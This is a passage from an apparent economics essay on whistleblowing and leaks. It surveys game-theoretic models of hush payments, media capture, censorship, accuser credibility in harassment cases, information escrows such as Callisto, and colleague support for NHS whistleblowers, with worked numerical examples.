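| Chief executive's shares | 20%, held to the end | 7.8%, free to sell early |
| Each manager's effort | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Value investors see at first | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| True value | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The bribe, about 0.07, explains little of the fall in effort. A chief executive who can fake success is less willing to pay for real success, and the model's formulas imply that this alone would cut effort to 0.33. The bribe lowers it further, to 0.31. The example is therefore better evidence that fraud weakens incentives inside a firm than that hush payments do.

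The original shareholders may still want the fraud, because they can sell shares to investors who believe the inflated report. In the example, they choose the contract that leads to inflated reports if they plan to keep less than 65% of the shares.

Insiders can also deter fraud without ever reporting it, if buying their silence would cost the chief executive too much. Suppose the chief executive holds 10% of the shares to sell early and 10% to keep, and inflating the results costs the firm 0.5. The chief executive then inflates them only if managers get less than five-sixths of the gain from a deal to stay silent. Friebel and Guriev expected the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to reduce fraud partly in this way, because it made speaking up easier for insiders and forced executives to share the proceeds with more people.

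How much hush payments damage incentives depends on who holds the evidence. When a firm under-reports its profits to avoid tax, the managers of its successful divisions know that the official figure is too low, so paying them to keep quiet rewards success.

The firm can also keep managers quiet without bribing them in cash. It can give them bonuses tied to the short-term share price, which have the same effect in the model as a bribe, since a manager who reports the fraud loses the bonus. It can promote people who know about the fraud, in which case the worst managers rise fastest. Or it can stop checking whether managers steal, because a manager who has stolen can't safely accuse anyone else. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts, Sherron Watkins sent the chairman a memo on behalf of those who "didn't get rich", asking whether Enron had become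 a risky place to work, but she didn't take it outside the company.

Bargaining can also fail. Whitley, an executive whom Coca-Cola had laid off, asked for $44.4 million and claimed that the dismissal was retaliation for raising concerns about accounting fraud. The company refused, the accusation became public, and regulators brought charges. Whitley eventually settled for $100,000, a severance package of $140,000 and $300,000 in legal fees. Insiders who ask for money reveal who they are, so if the company refuses, they face the risks of a leak without the protection of anonymity.

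### Paying the outlets

An institution that can't buy an insider's silence might be able to buy a news outlet's. Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (2006) models a politician who wants to keep bad news from voters. All n outlets hold the same proof. If m of them publish, each of those earns a/m, and one is enough to inform every voter. The politician gains r by staying in office and can offer to pay each outlet to stay silent.

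To keep a story quiet, a politician has to pay each outlet a, the full amount it would earn as the only publisher. Paying a/n, its share if all n outlets published, is not enough, because an outlet that expects the others to accept will have the story to itself if it refuses. One refusal ruins the plan, so the politician buys either every outlet or none. If a sole publisher earns 10 and silence is worth 30 to the politician, buying two outlets costs 20 and leaves a gain of 10, buying three costs 30 and leaves nothing, and buying four costs more than silence is worth.

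| Outlets with the story | Earnings of each if all publish | Payment needed for each | Total cost | Story comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | no |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | no |
| 3 | 3.3 | 10 | 30 | no (the politician just breaks even) |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 | yes |

With four outlets, the story is worth only 10 to the whole industry, yet suppressing it costs 40.

Some payments are more efficient than others. Let τ be what it costs the politician to give an outlet's owner a benefit worth 1. Capture then succeeds if

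n ≤ r / (τa).

A regulation that helps the owner's other businesses might be worth 10 to the owner and cost the politician only 5. The politician's cost per unit of benefit to the owner, τ, is then 0.5, and the politician can silence six outlets instead of three. If the risk of prosecution doubles the cost of every payment, τ = 2 and the politician can silence only one. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media and highest for private companies with many small shareholders.

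Bribes can also keep outlets in business. Suppose that evidence of wrongdoing turns up half the time and that starting an outlet costs 2. Without bribes, the market supports two outlets, because each expects to earn 2.5 and a third would reduce that to 1.7. But the politician can afford to silence three, so a third outlet opens, and each expects to earn 5 in bribes for not publishing. If starting an outlet costs only 1, the market supports five without bribes, and the press stays free. A large number of newspapers is therefore good evidence of a free press only if readers and advertisers are paying for them.

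The best-known real case is Peru in the 1990s, where the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos kept records of his bribes, some of them on video. Besley and Prat cite research by McMillan and Zoido showing that he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. Besley and Prat also compare 88 countries and find that chief executives had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned at least 30% of the newspaper market, against 5.2 years elsewhere. They call this evidence crude, and it can't show whether state ownership keeps leaders in power, because a leader who has been in office for 12 years has had plenty of time to acquire newspapers.

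Capture lowers a leak's chance of success but doesn't change the break-even probability. At B = 100, c = 10 and P = 90, an insider who thinks a leak has a 60% chance of success should speak. If there is also a 30% chance that the institution will buy the outlet, the chance of success falls to 42%, and the insider should stay silent.

The insider can make the story more expensive to suppress by giving the documents to more outlets. In the example, silencing one outlet costs 10 and silencing four costs 40. But four outlets share the readers, so each has less reason to spend money checking the story. Each added outlet could also make a mistake that exposes the source, as happened to Reality Winner.

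### What the public learns from silence

A government can block a story without paying anyone. In the game by Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, doing so lowers the institution's payoff by H and a successful attempt ends the matter, but readers who know about censorship may wonder what they aren't seeing.

Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a government is doing something seriously wrong. If it is, somebody leaks the story half the time, and if it isn't, there is nothing to leak. With a free press, hearing no news lowers their suspicion somewhat. Out of 100 such governments, 10 are guilty and unexposed and 80 are innocent, so the chance of wrongdoing after no news is 10/90, or 11%. If the governments block every leak, all 100 look the same and suspicion stays at 20%.

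Whether censorship helps the government depends on how much suspicion people will tolerate before they protest. The table gives the share of the time that they protest when that limit is 15% and when it is 50%.

| Leaks blocked | Suspicion after no news | Protest above 15% | Protest above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 10% of the time | 10% of the time |
| 40% | 14.9% | 6% of the time | 6% of the time |
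| All | 20% | always | never |

A government should block everything if its public is patient, but it does far better with a free press if its public is restless, because people can then see, most of the time, that nothing has come out. *State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015) reaches a similar result in a richer model. A ruler who faces a serious risk of revolt prefers media that uncover almost everything to media that uncover almost nothing, and the reverse holds when the risk is small.

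The middle row is the best a government can do with a restless public, but it is hard to reach. Once a leak arrives, letting it run means certain exposure, while blocking it only leaves the public unsure. The government would therefore like to block this leak too, and because the public knows that, it becomes more suspicious when no bad news appears. Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove that whenever censorship has any cost, a ruler who can't commit in advance to a censorship policy censors more than is good for him. He would gain by binding himself to censor slightly less, for example by leaving the decision to officials who find censorship more costly than he does.

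Technology that makes censorship harder can help a ruler, because people are more likely to believe a promise to censor less. In the model, this happens only when censorship is already fairly difficult. If censorship is almost effortless, making it slightly harder only hurts the ruler.

Governments don't treat all bad news alike. Suppose the truth about a government is terrible (−21) with probability 10%, slightly bad (−1) with probability 40%, and good (+5) with probability 50%, for an average of 0. Outlets discover the truth half the time, and the government blocks only the terrible news. Readers who hear nothing then expect about −1.9, so the government is better off letting them read the −1 story, even if it could block it without effort or expense. If outlets discover the truth 90% of the time, silence is much more suspicious, and readers who hear nothing expect about −10. A government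 therefore censors less when the press is better at discovering the truth, because more kinds of bad news do less harm than silence.

Later models give other reasons for restraint. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, a government limits censorship because it relies on public information to know when repression is necessary. Hauser (2023) studies a company that can hide bad news about its product. If hiding it is cheap, the company never invests in quality, and its profits approach the lowest possible level. If hiding it is moderately expensive, quality can stay high, and the company may do better than one that can't hide anything.

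Censorship doesn't always leave the public worse informed. In *A dynamic model of censorship* (Sun, 2024), someone can hide bad news from an evaluator who decides whether to fire them. When bad news is ambiguous, good performers hide it more aggressively than bad ones, so the bad news that gets through is stronger evidence of a bad performer. When a single piece of bad news is conclusive, censorship hurts the evaluator. A leaked document that proves a crime is closer to conclusive bad news.

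### When censorship backfires

Sudden censorship can increase access to information, although these models assume that blocked information stays blocked. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people in mainland China were using. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) reports that about 53% of active users kept using Instagram through software that evades the block. One such app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China within a day. The same software opened sites that the government had blocked years earlier, and the number of new Twitter accounts created from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block.

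Hobbs and Roberts describe a gateway effect: when China blocked Instagram, people who wanted to keep using it found a tool that also unlocked political material. This differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Access to Instagram still fell by nearly half. Before the block, only about 0.026% of Chinese internet users were on Twitter, so ordinary, long-standing censorship was working very well.

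People rarely read leaks out of habit, so blocking one article shouldn't produce a gateway effect. For a single story, the Streisand effect matters more, and nobody knows how common it is. *Exploring the Streisand effect*, a review of the subject, concludes that a large backlash usually needs organised opponents who know how to use the media. Failed attempts at censorship are more likely to become known than successful ones, so the well-known examples probably exaggerate the risk of backlash.

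Other studies suggest that most people don't seek out censored information. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people in China access to an uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone didn't lead them to read politically sensitive news, but temporary encouragement did, and the habit lasted. Yang (2025), in *Normalization of Censorship*, finds that governments can reduce resistance by censoring everyday material too, because people then come to see censorship as normal and less serious.

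A sudden ban can also work in a democracy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union banned Russian state-backed news outlets. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2025), in *Censorship in Democracy*, analysed 677,780 tweets from 146,633 users and found that the ban cut pro-Russian tweets per active user per day by 10.9%, with no sign that other suppliers filled the gap. That ban targeted propaganda, however, and banning a leak that embarrasses a government may make some people want to read it.

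A backlash against censorship may not make up for the insider's lower chance of success. Suppose a leak would succeed 60% of the time without censorship, which makes it worth 14 at B = 100, c = 10 and P = 90. Now suppose the institution tries to censor every leak that would otherwise succeed, and each failed attempt doubles the audience and raises B to 200. The insider is better off than without censorship only if the attempts fail more than 65% of the time. If they fail half the time, the leak is worth −13.

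### Telling fewer people

An institution can also act before there is anything to leak, by changing what it tells its staff. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) models a manager who divides the firm's cash between a new project and his own pocket. The firm publishes a noisy figure for how the project is going, and the manager sends an employee a private message about it. The employee uses both to decide what to do, and the firm loses money if that decision doesn't fit the facts. The employee can also leak the manager's message to investors, and a larger bounty for leaking makes the leak more accurate.

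The manager's pay depends on the share price. When the bounty rises, leaks become more accurate and investors rely on them more. The price then responds more to how the project is really going, so the manager steals less. But an optimistic message now raises the price if it leaks, so the manager exaggerates more to his own employee, who then makes worse decisions.

The table shows the firm's expected value for different bounties, calculated from the paper's formulas. Every other quantity except the cost of bad decisions is set to 1, including the firm's starting cash.

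| Bounty | Cash the manager takes | Value if bad decisions cost little | Value if they cost twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.59 | 0.40 |

A larger bounty always reduces theft, but in the last column the firm does best with a bounty of about 0.5 and does worse with a bounty of 2 or 3 than with none. Banerjee and colleagues find that more accurate public figures avoid this problem, because they discourage theft and also reduce investors' reliance on leaks.

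Their measure of efficiency counts only the firm's value. If the misconduct were dumping chemicals in a river, everyone else might be better off with a less efficient firm that dumped less.

The manager in this model exaggerates but still talks. According to Banerjee and colleagues, Nan and Zheng (2023) study a manager who may discover a product defect and decides whether to tell an employee, who can either fix it or report it outside. If the rewards for reporting are very large, the manager doesn't tell the employee and nobody fixes the defect. There is little evidence for either effect. A 2010 study by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal found that companies whose employees made allegations were more likely to have unclear internal communication, but unclear communication may also be why those employees went outside.

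Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, hoped that leaks would damage secretive or unjust organisations. In a December 2006 blog post, quoted at length in Friedman's *Interesting Piece on Assange*, he argued that leaks make the leaders of such organisations afraid of their own staff. The leaders then cut back internal communication, and this "secrecy tax" makes the organisation think less well. He argued that open and just organisations suffer much less, so easier leaking favours them.

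In a small example, an organisation has 30 staff and can tell any number of them about its plans. The first person told adds 12 to the quality of the work, the second adds 6, the third 4, and the Nth 12/N. Each person told also has a fixed chance of leaking the plans.

| Harm from a leak | Chance of a leak per person | People told | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 12 | 25 |
| 100 | 4% | 3 | 10 |
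| 1 | 1% | 30 | 48 |
| 1 | 4% | 30 | 47 |

When leaking becomes four times as likely, an organisation with a damaging secret loses more than half its value, while one with little to hide is barely affected.

But the tax falls on anyone whom a leak would hurt, whether or not they have done wrong. A leak would also do 100 of harm to a mediator between two armies or a company with an unpatented design. A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva similarly objected that discretion is valuable in good government, and questioned whether leaks would have the effect Assange wanted. Friedman called the idea ingenious but didn't know whether it would work.

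Restricting information also makes leaking riskier for the insiders who still know. If the institution can only guess at the source, cutting the number who know from 12 to three raises the break-even probability from 16% to 31% at B = 100, c = 10 and P = 90. The other nine have nothing to report. And if managers have been exaggerating to their staff, as in the model by Banerjee and colleagues, a leaked memo is weaker evidence of what happened, so the remaining insiders are less likely to reach the higher break-even probability.

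## When several people could report the same wrongdoer

When an institution shares its secrets with fewer people, it also leaves fewer people who can back up an insider's story. This matters most when the only evidence is one person's word against another's, as is common with harassment or a bribe offered in private. An investigator may ignore one such accusation but act on two, so each insider's payoff depends on whether someone else reports too.

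### The coordination condition

Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, could each accuse the same boss, and a court convicts only if both do. A conviction is worth b to Ana. If she accuses the boss and Ben doesn't, the boss keeps the job and retaliates, which costs her r. If she stays silent, she gets 0. With π as the chance that Ben accuses the boss, speaking is worth πb − (1 − π)r to Ana, so she speaks when

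π ≥ r / (b + r).

This is Ercole's break-even probability with no fixed cost of reporting, but the chance of success is now the chance that Ben speaks, and Ben is making the same calculation about Ana. With b = 60 and r = 40, the break-even probability is 0.4. If each is sure that the other will speak, both speak and get 60, but if each expects the other to stay silent, both stay silent, and neither can gain by speaking alone.

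Ana may not know whether the boss harmed Ben. Suppose Ben would accuse the boss with probability 0.9 if the boss had harmed him and 0.1 if not, perhaps out of a grudge. If there is an even chance that the boss harmed him, the probability π that he accuses the boss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and Ana speaks. But if she knows that this boss never harms more than one person, she can infer that Ben was not harmed, so π is 0.1 and she stays silent.

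An employee the boss hasn't harmed draws the opposite conclusion. Suppose the boss harms Ana 30% of the time, Ben 30% of the time and nobody 40% of the time. If the boss hasn't harmed Ana, the chance that Ben is a victim is 0.3/0.7, or 43%, so she puts the chance that Ben will speak at 44%.

| Whom the boss harms | Chance that Ben speaks, if Ana is a victim | Chance that Ben speaks, if she isn't |
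|---|---|---|
| Each of them half the time, independently | 50% | 50% |
| Only one of them, 60% of the time | 10% | 44% |
| Both or neither | 90% | 10% |

In the middle row, victims stay silent, while people with grudges and the same payoffs make false accusations. In the last row, victims report and people with grudges stay silent. The boss chooses the pattern, and Ben's 90% should depend on what he expects Ana to do, so the next step is to work out all these choices together.

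### Why a wrongdoer might stop at one victim

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019, with several later versions) models a boss who decides whom to harm, two employees who decide whether to accuse the boss, and a judge who convicts if the probability that the boss harmed at least one employee is high enough. Each employee knows only whether they were harmed themselves. Employees differ in how much they want the boss convicted, whatever the boss did, so some accusations are false.

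Suppose the punishment is very large compared with what the boss gains from an offence. If a single accusation could lead to conviction, two would guarantee it, because the second accusation makes it more likely that the boss harmed somebody. That would deter every boss. But a judge who knew that no boss offends would dismiss all accusations, and offending would be safe again. So in equilibrium, one accusation never leads to conviction, and even two do so only some of the time.

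If conviction takes accusations from two employees, a boss who harms one of them is convicted only if the other makes a false accusation. Harming one is therefore much safer than harming both, so the boss harms one at most. A victim infers that the other employee probably has nothing to report, and becomes less willing to speak. The other employee infers that there may be a victim, and becomes more willing to accuse the boss falsely. Accusations are therefore weaker evidence of guilt, and the boss risks less by harming someone.

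An example with invented payoffs, solved using the equations in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), shows how large the effect can be. The judge must be 90% sure of guilt to convict, and the boss's loss from conviction is 330 times the gain from one offence. The value an employee places on a conviction is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for victims and 0 for others. An accuser loses 0.1 if the accusation fails.

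| | One employee | Two employees, accusations pooled | Two employees, each accusation judged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims who accuse | 8.4% | 15.9% | 8.4% |
| Others who accuse | 0.9% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| Bosses who harm somebody | 48% | 84% | 73% |
| Offences per boss | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Adding a second employee makes an accusation weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because it almost doubles the share of victims who speak but raises false accusations tenfold. With one employee, a victim is nearly ten times as likely to accuse as a non-victim, but with two, a victim is less than 1.7 times as likely. Since more victims speak when there are two employees, the problem is not that each leaves accusing to the other.

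Pei and Strulovici prove that as punishment grows, the probability of wrongdoing approaches zero with one employee, but with two it approaches the judge's standard of proof, 90% in this example. With one employee, the risk of retaliation makes accusations more reliable. Severe punishment makes judges convict less often after an accusation, so only people who care a great deal about conviction will risk retaliation, and nearly all of them are victims. If accusing carried no risk, harsher punishment would stop making accusations more reliable.

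The problem gets worse with three or more employees. Pei and Strulovici (2024) prove in *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?* that if the punishment is severe enough, a judge who pools accusations convicts only if every potential witness accuses the boss. In practice, courts and employers often act on a few accusers out of many possible ones, so the theorem is better read as describing a tendency.

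The prediction that bosses restrain themselves is harder to accept given cases like that of the American football coach Jerry Sandusky, whom prosecutors accused of more than a hundred incidents of child abuse. Pei and Strulovici answer that serial abusers can exist as long as they are rare compared with people who offend only when they expect to gain from it. A serial abuser's victim can't tell which kind of person they are dealing with, so they will probably assume it is the more common kind and expect to be the only victim. On this account, some serial abusers escape because their victims underestimate how many other victims there are.

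The model also needs wrongdoing to be common. In the pooled example, the judge would think a boss 83% likely to be guilty even if nobody complained. If many bosses would never offend, the rest offend more often and sometimes harm both employees. But in the 2020 version, a victim still has less reason than a non-victim to expect a second accusation.

### Four remedies and their costs

One remedy is to judge each accusation separately and convict only if some particular offence is likely enough. The boss's risk from one offence then doesn't depend on the other offence, so a victim learns nothing discouraging about the other employee. In the example, accusations become as informative as with one employee.

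A judge may find this rule hard to apply. Pei and Strulovici describe a defendant who has a 49.5% chance of having harmed each of two people and certainly did not harm both, and who is therefore 99% likely to be guilty of something. Another defendant faces a single accusation that is 51% likely to be true. If conviction requires more than a 50% probability for a specific offence, the judge must acquit the first defendant and convict the second. A court can bind itself to such a rule by law, but a company may not be able to if its customers have read about two such managers.

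Separate judgment also allows some bosses to harm both employees, as the last row of the table shows. As a result, the average number of offences per boss rises from 0.84 to 0.96, even though the share of bosses who harm somebody falls from 84% to 73%. If the punishment is about 830 times the gain instead of 330, separate judgment is better on both measures, with 0.79 offences per boss against 0.85.

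The 2020 version favoured separate judgment for criminal trials. The following year's revision, also called *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021), is more cautious. It asks which rule leads to the fewest offences when the punishment is severe and the court will accept only a certain share of wrongful convictions. The answer is either to require both accusers or to give each accusation the same weight, depending on that share and on how common grudges are. If grudges follow the bell curve from the example, the formulas give these limits:

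| Share of convictions that may be wrongful | Offences per boss if both must accuse | Offences per boss if each accusation counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The two rules are equally good at about 23%. Requiring both accusers is also less fair, because as the punishment grows, an innocent boss becomes almost as likely to be convicted as a guilty one. According to Pei (2026), the *RAND Journal of Economics* has asked for a revised version of the paper.

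A second remedy is a milder punishment. Within a middle range of severity, one accusation is sometimes enough to convict, and a second adds less to the risk. A boss who has harmed one person then loses little by harming the other, so bosses harm both or neither. This is the last row of the table for Ana and Ben, where victims expect the other person to accuse too and people with grudges don't. Fewer bosses offend, but those who do have more victims. The result goes against Gary Becker's standard argument in the economics of crime that very severe punishment is the cheapest way to deter.

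An investigator could also pay anyone who accuses alone. If Ana received 30 for accusing when Ben stayed silent, her loss from accusing alone would fall from 40 to 10, and her threshold from 0.4 to 10/70, or about 0.14. But somebody has to fund these payments, and Ana and the boss could stage a lone accusation, which convicts nobody, and split the money. Fining people who stay silent when others accuse would fund the payments, but it would give Ben a reason to accuse an innocent boss whenever he expected Ana to.

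The last remedy is to put fewer people under each boss. Pei and Strulovici find that a boss with more potential victims is more likely to harm someone, because the accusations become less credible. Dividing a department among several managers might therefore help, though it would require more managers.

### Waiting for somebody else to go first

In Pei and Strulovici's main model everyone decides at the same time, but real accusers can wait. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, ask why so many accusations of sexual misconduct are made years after the event, and whether the public should trust late accusations less.

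A guilty person may harm somebody in each of two periods, and an innocent person may acquire an enemy in each. Accusers don't know whether they are the first or the second, and the authorities act only if there are two accusations. Victims and enemies gain the same amount from an arrest, and the personal loss from accusing varies from person to person in the same way for both groups, so without further assumptions nobody could tell victims from enemies.

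They differ because of an assumption that sexual offenders tend to repeat their crimes. A victim therefore thinks it more likely that another accuser exists than an enemy of an innocent person does. Pei and Strulovici conclude the reverse, which is why the models disagree.

An accuser who waits avoids the burden of speaking if nobody else ever does, and bears it later if somebody does. The advantage of speaking first is that it brings out anyone who was waiting, since a second accusation is sure to succeed. Lee and Suen prove that a higher chance of another accuser strengthens the case for speaking first more than the case for waiting. In one of their examples, a victim puts the chance of another accuser at 30% and an enemy at 10%, and both value an arrest one period later at 80% of an arrest now. About 22% of victims then speak at once, compared with 8% of enemies.

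Most victims in this example wait, so a delay is no sign that an accusation is false. It does make the accusation slightly weaker evidence, since enemies are even more likely to wait. If victims of the guilty are as common as enemies of the innocent, and people start out 20% sure of guilt, the model's formulas give:

| Accusations | Times as likely if the person is guilty | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|
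| One prompt | 2.4 | 38% |
| Two prompt | 8.1 | 67% |
| One prompt, then one delayed | 6.8 | 63% |

Lee and Suen conclude that the public is right to be sceptical about delayed reports, but in this example the delay lowers the chance of guilt by only four percentage points. Dismissing the late accusation altogether is therefore a bigger mistake than ignoring the delay.

The Sandusky case fits the model. Authorities told the first accuser in 2008 that they needed more victims before they could charge Sandusky, and they arrested him only after a second report, made in 2010, of an incident more than ten years earlier. The evidence for the key assumption is weaker. Lee and Suen cite a 1982 study in which most sexual offenders had more than one conviction for sexual assault and admitted to several times as many assaults. But repeat offenders are more likely to end up in such a sample, because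 each offence is another chance of being caught. The assumption might fail for other kinds of wrongdoing, such as accounting fraud, if a fraudster who has involved one employee avoids involving another.

### Holding reports until a second one arrives

If nobody wants to go first, a third party can collect accusations and pass them on only when there are enough. Lee and Suen trace this idea, called an "information escrow", to a 2012 article by the legal scholars Ayres and Unkovic. A non-profit organisation put it into practice with Callisto, an online system that eight American universities had adopted by late 2017. Students could report someone to the university directly, or file a report that the university would see only if another student named the same person.

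Under such a scheme, Ana risks little if she is the only one to report. If unmatched reports never leak, her threshold falls from 0.4 to zero. If one in ten leaks and leads to retaliation, her expected loss is 4 instead of 40, and her threshold is 4/64, or about 0.06. She will therefore report even if she believes there is only a 10% chance that Ben will.

Deposit schemes, which keep reports hidden until two arrive, may not achieve much. If a boss harmed only one person, that person's report can be matched only by a false one. The schemes therefore work against repeat offenders but do nothing against the careful wrongdoer in Pei and Strulovici's model, who could respond by stopping at one victim per university. Pei and Strulovici also argue that the schemes replace unreported offences with false accusations, because people with grudges no longer risk anything either.

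Lee and Suen reach a similar conclusion. When depositing a report has almost no downside, every victim and every enemy of the accused does so at once, so victims' eagerness to speak first no longer distinguishes them from enemies. In the example, two matched reports are only 3 times as likely if the person is guilty as if the person is innocent, which raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 43%. For two prompt public accusations, the ratio is 8.1.

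The scheme's effect depends on how sure the university must be before it acts. Suppose 40% is enough. Without the scheme, two victims of the same person get action only if at least one is willing to go first, which happens 40% of the time. With the scheme, they always get action. Two enemies of an innocent person also always succeed, up from 16% of the time. If the university must be 60% sure, two public accusations are enough but two matched reports are not. Students who foresee this have no reason to deposit a report, and a university that accepted reports only through the scheme would receive fewer than before.

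The backfire depends on false accusers being as willing as victims to deposit a report. Requiring a detailed, signed statement and punishing proven lies might deter some false accusers. Lee and Suen test none of this against data on how students used Callisto, and the number of universities that adopted it doesn't show how many reports were matched or whether the matched ones were true. Pei and Strulovici quote a different objection from Keith Hiatt, of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, who feared that Callisto could entrench the attitude that women need corroboration before anyone believes them.

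### The Weinstein accusations

Journalists can do the same job as a deposit scheme. Lee and Suen give the example of *The New York Times*, which published its story about Harvey Weinstein in October 2017 after gathering allegations from several women. None of them faced the consequences of accusing him publicly until the newspaper had corroboration and was ready to print.

A reporter can tell a hesitant source that others have already talked, which raises the source's estimate of π. A student using Callisto couldn't see whether anyone else had filed a report. Unlike the software, the reporter can also question each woman and check dates and documents before publishing, which makes a false match less likely. But each source has to trust the reporter not to reveal her name early and to keep working on the story.

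Once the story was out, more women came forward, as Lee and Suen's model predicts. An accuser who joins others risks less than the first and is more likely to succeed. Many of these accusations concerned events from years before. In the model, such delays occur when victims wait for someone else to come forward.

Weinstein didn't show the restraint that offenders show in Pei and Strulovici's model, and his hush payments may help to explain why. In the model, a second victim is dangerous to the offender because she could join the first in accusing him. If the first has taken money and signed a confidentiality agreement, the second is alone again, and if she settles too, so is the third. Lee and Suen acknowledge that their model leaves out such settlements, although the settlements clearly helped keep accusations quiet.

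Under the coordination condition, a settlement can also silence women who never received any money. Suppose Ana is certain that the boss has harmed Ben too, and that Ben would speak 90% of the time if he were free to. Her π is then 0.9, so at a threshold of 0.4 she speaks. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the boss has already bought Ben's silence, π falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and she keeps quiet.

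## Colleagues who support, ignore or attack the reporter

Most people who could back up a report are not victims. The staff of a hospital ward may have watched a surgeon make mistakes for months, but each of them has a job to protect and may have made a few mistakes too. Ercole's model of the National Health Service (NHS) adds these colleagues to the contest between the reporter and management. Ercole argues that they determine the outcome of most cases, and that thirty years of reform achieved little because it ignored them.

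The players are an insider, the managers of an NHS trust (the local body that runs a hospital) and a large group of colleagues. In each period a violation of severity θ occurs, and the insider sees θ. If the insider reports the violation, each colleague forms a slightly inaccurate impression of θ and then supports the report, stays out of it, or builds a case against the reporter. Managers can't see θ. They see the share of colleagues who support the report and any complaints about the reporter, then uphold or reject the report.

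### Supporting or staying out

Leaving attacks aside for now, a colleague's payoffs are:

| | Managers uphold the report | Managers reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague supports it | Bθ − k − φH | −k − R |
| Colleague stays out | 0 | b − x |

B, which stood for the reporter's own benefit in earlier sections, is here the credit a supporter earns for each unit of severity, and k is the time and friction involved in supporting the reporter. H is the harm a colleague would suffer from a full investigation of their own conduct, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that scrutiny that falls on a witness. R is the reputation lost by backing a failed report, b is the reward for staying out, such as a manager's approval, and x is the expected harm to a bystander if the truth comes out later.

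The term φH is the most original part of the model. Supporting a report means giving evidence, and a nurse who testifies that a ward was unsafe for a year also tells the investigators who was working there. Colleagues who privately believe the report may therefore keep quiet, which suits managers who would rather not investigate, even if the two groups have no agreement.

If managers uphold the report, a supporter ends up ahead of a bystander by Bθ − k − φH. If they reject it, the supporter ends up behind by

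Δ = k + R + b − x.

Suppose B = 1, k = 1, H = 4, Δ = 2 and a witness bears half the scrutiny (φ = 0.5). At a severity of 5, a witness who supports the report gains 2 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. Colleagues will therefore support the report if they expect the others to, and stay silent if they expect silence. Both outcomes are equilibria, as they were for two victims of the same boss, so the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs.

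### How small differences select one outcome

Economists developed the theory of global games for this kind of problem and have used it to study bank runs and currency attacks. It assumes that each person observes the situation with a small private error. In the hospital, one colleague might judge the severity to be 5.1 and another 4.9, and neither knows the other's estimate.

Some violations are so grave that managers can't refuse to act, so a colleague who sees one will support the report whatever the others do. A colleague with a slightly lower reading of the severity knows that many others probably have readings in that range and will support the report, so this colleague does too. The same reasoning then applies to successively lower readings. Similar reasoning starts from trivial violations, which managers always dismiss, and leads colleagues with successively higher readings to stay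 out. If the errors in these readings are small, the two arguments meet at a single severity, θ*, above which colleagues support the report and below which they stay out.

To find θ*, consider a colleague whose reading is exactly θ*. This person has no idea whether most colleagues have higher or lower readings, so every share of supporters from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. If managers need a share s* before they uphold a report, the chance of reaching it is 1 − s*. The colleague is indifferent when the expected gain from supporting equals the expected loss:

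(1 − s*)(Bθ* − k − φH) = s*Δ.

Dividing by 1 − s* and solving for θ* gives

θ* = [k + φH + (s*/(1 − s*))Δ] / B.

With the numbers above and s* = 0.5, the threshold is 1 + 4φ + 2. The table also covers cases where managers need less or more support.

| Share of supporters needed | No scrutiny of witnesses (φ = 0) | Half (φ = 0.5) | Full (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
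| 75% | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Colleagues therefore support the reporter of a severity 4 violation if witnesses are safe, but not if witnesses bear half the scrutiny, even though everyone's private opinion of the violation is the same in both cases.

### Why protecting the reporter may not help

The punishment P that the reporter suffers after a rejected report doesn't affect this threshold or the managers' decision, so a law that reduces P changes only the insider's own choice.

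In the example from the first section, protection that cut P from 90 to 40 lowered the insider's break-even probability from 53% to 36%. Suppose the violation has a severity of 4, witnesses bear half the scrutiny, and the insider guesses there is a 45% chance of success. Without protection, the insider stays silent. With it, the insider reports, the colleagues stay out, the managers reject the report, and the insider loses 50, including 10 for making the report. Protection has added one report, but the number upheld hasn't changed. Ercole concludes that reformers should count upheld reports rather than all reports.

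The result is weaker for a whole hospital than for a single violation. If the severity had been 6, the colleagues would have backed the report, but an insider who put the chance of their support at only 45% would have needed the protection to speak. Protection can therefore raise the number of upheld reports if some insiders underestimate their colleagues in this way, but it can't make colleagues back a report they would otherwise have abandoned.

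British policy has relied heavily on protecting the reporter. Protect, the charity formerly called Public Concern at Work, notes that the law gives whistleblowers employment rights if their employer victimises them but contains no rules on how the employer should respond to the concern.

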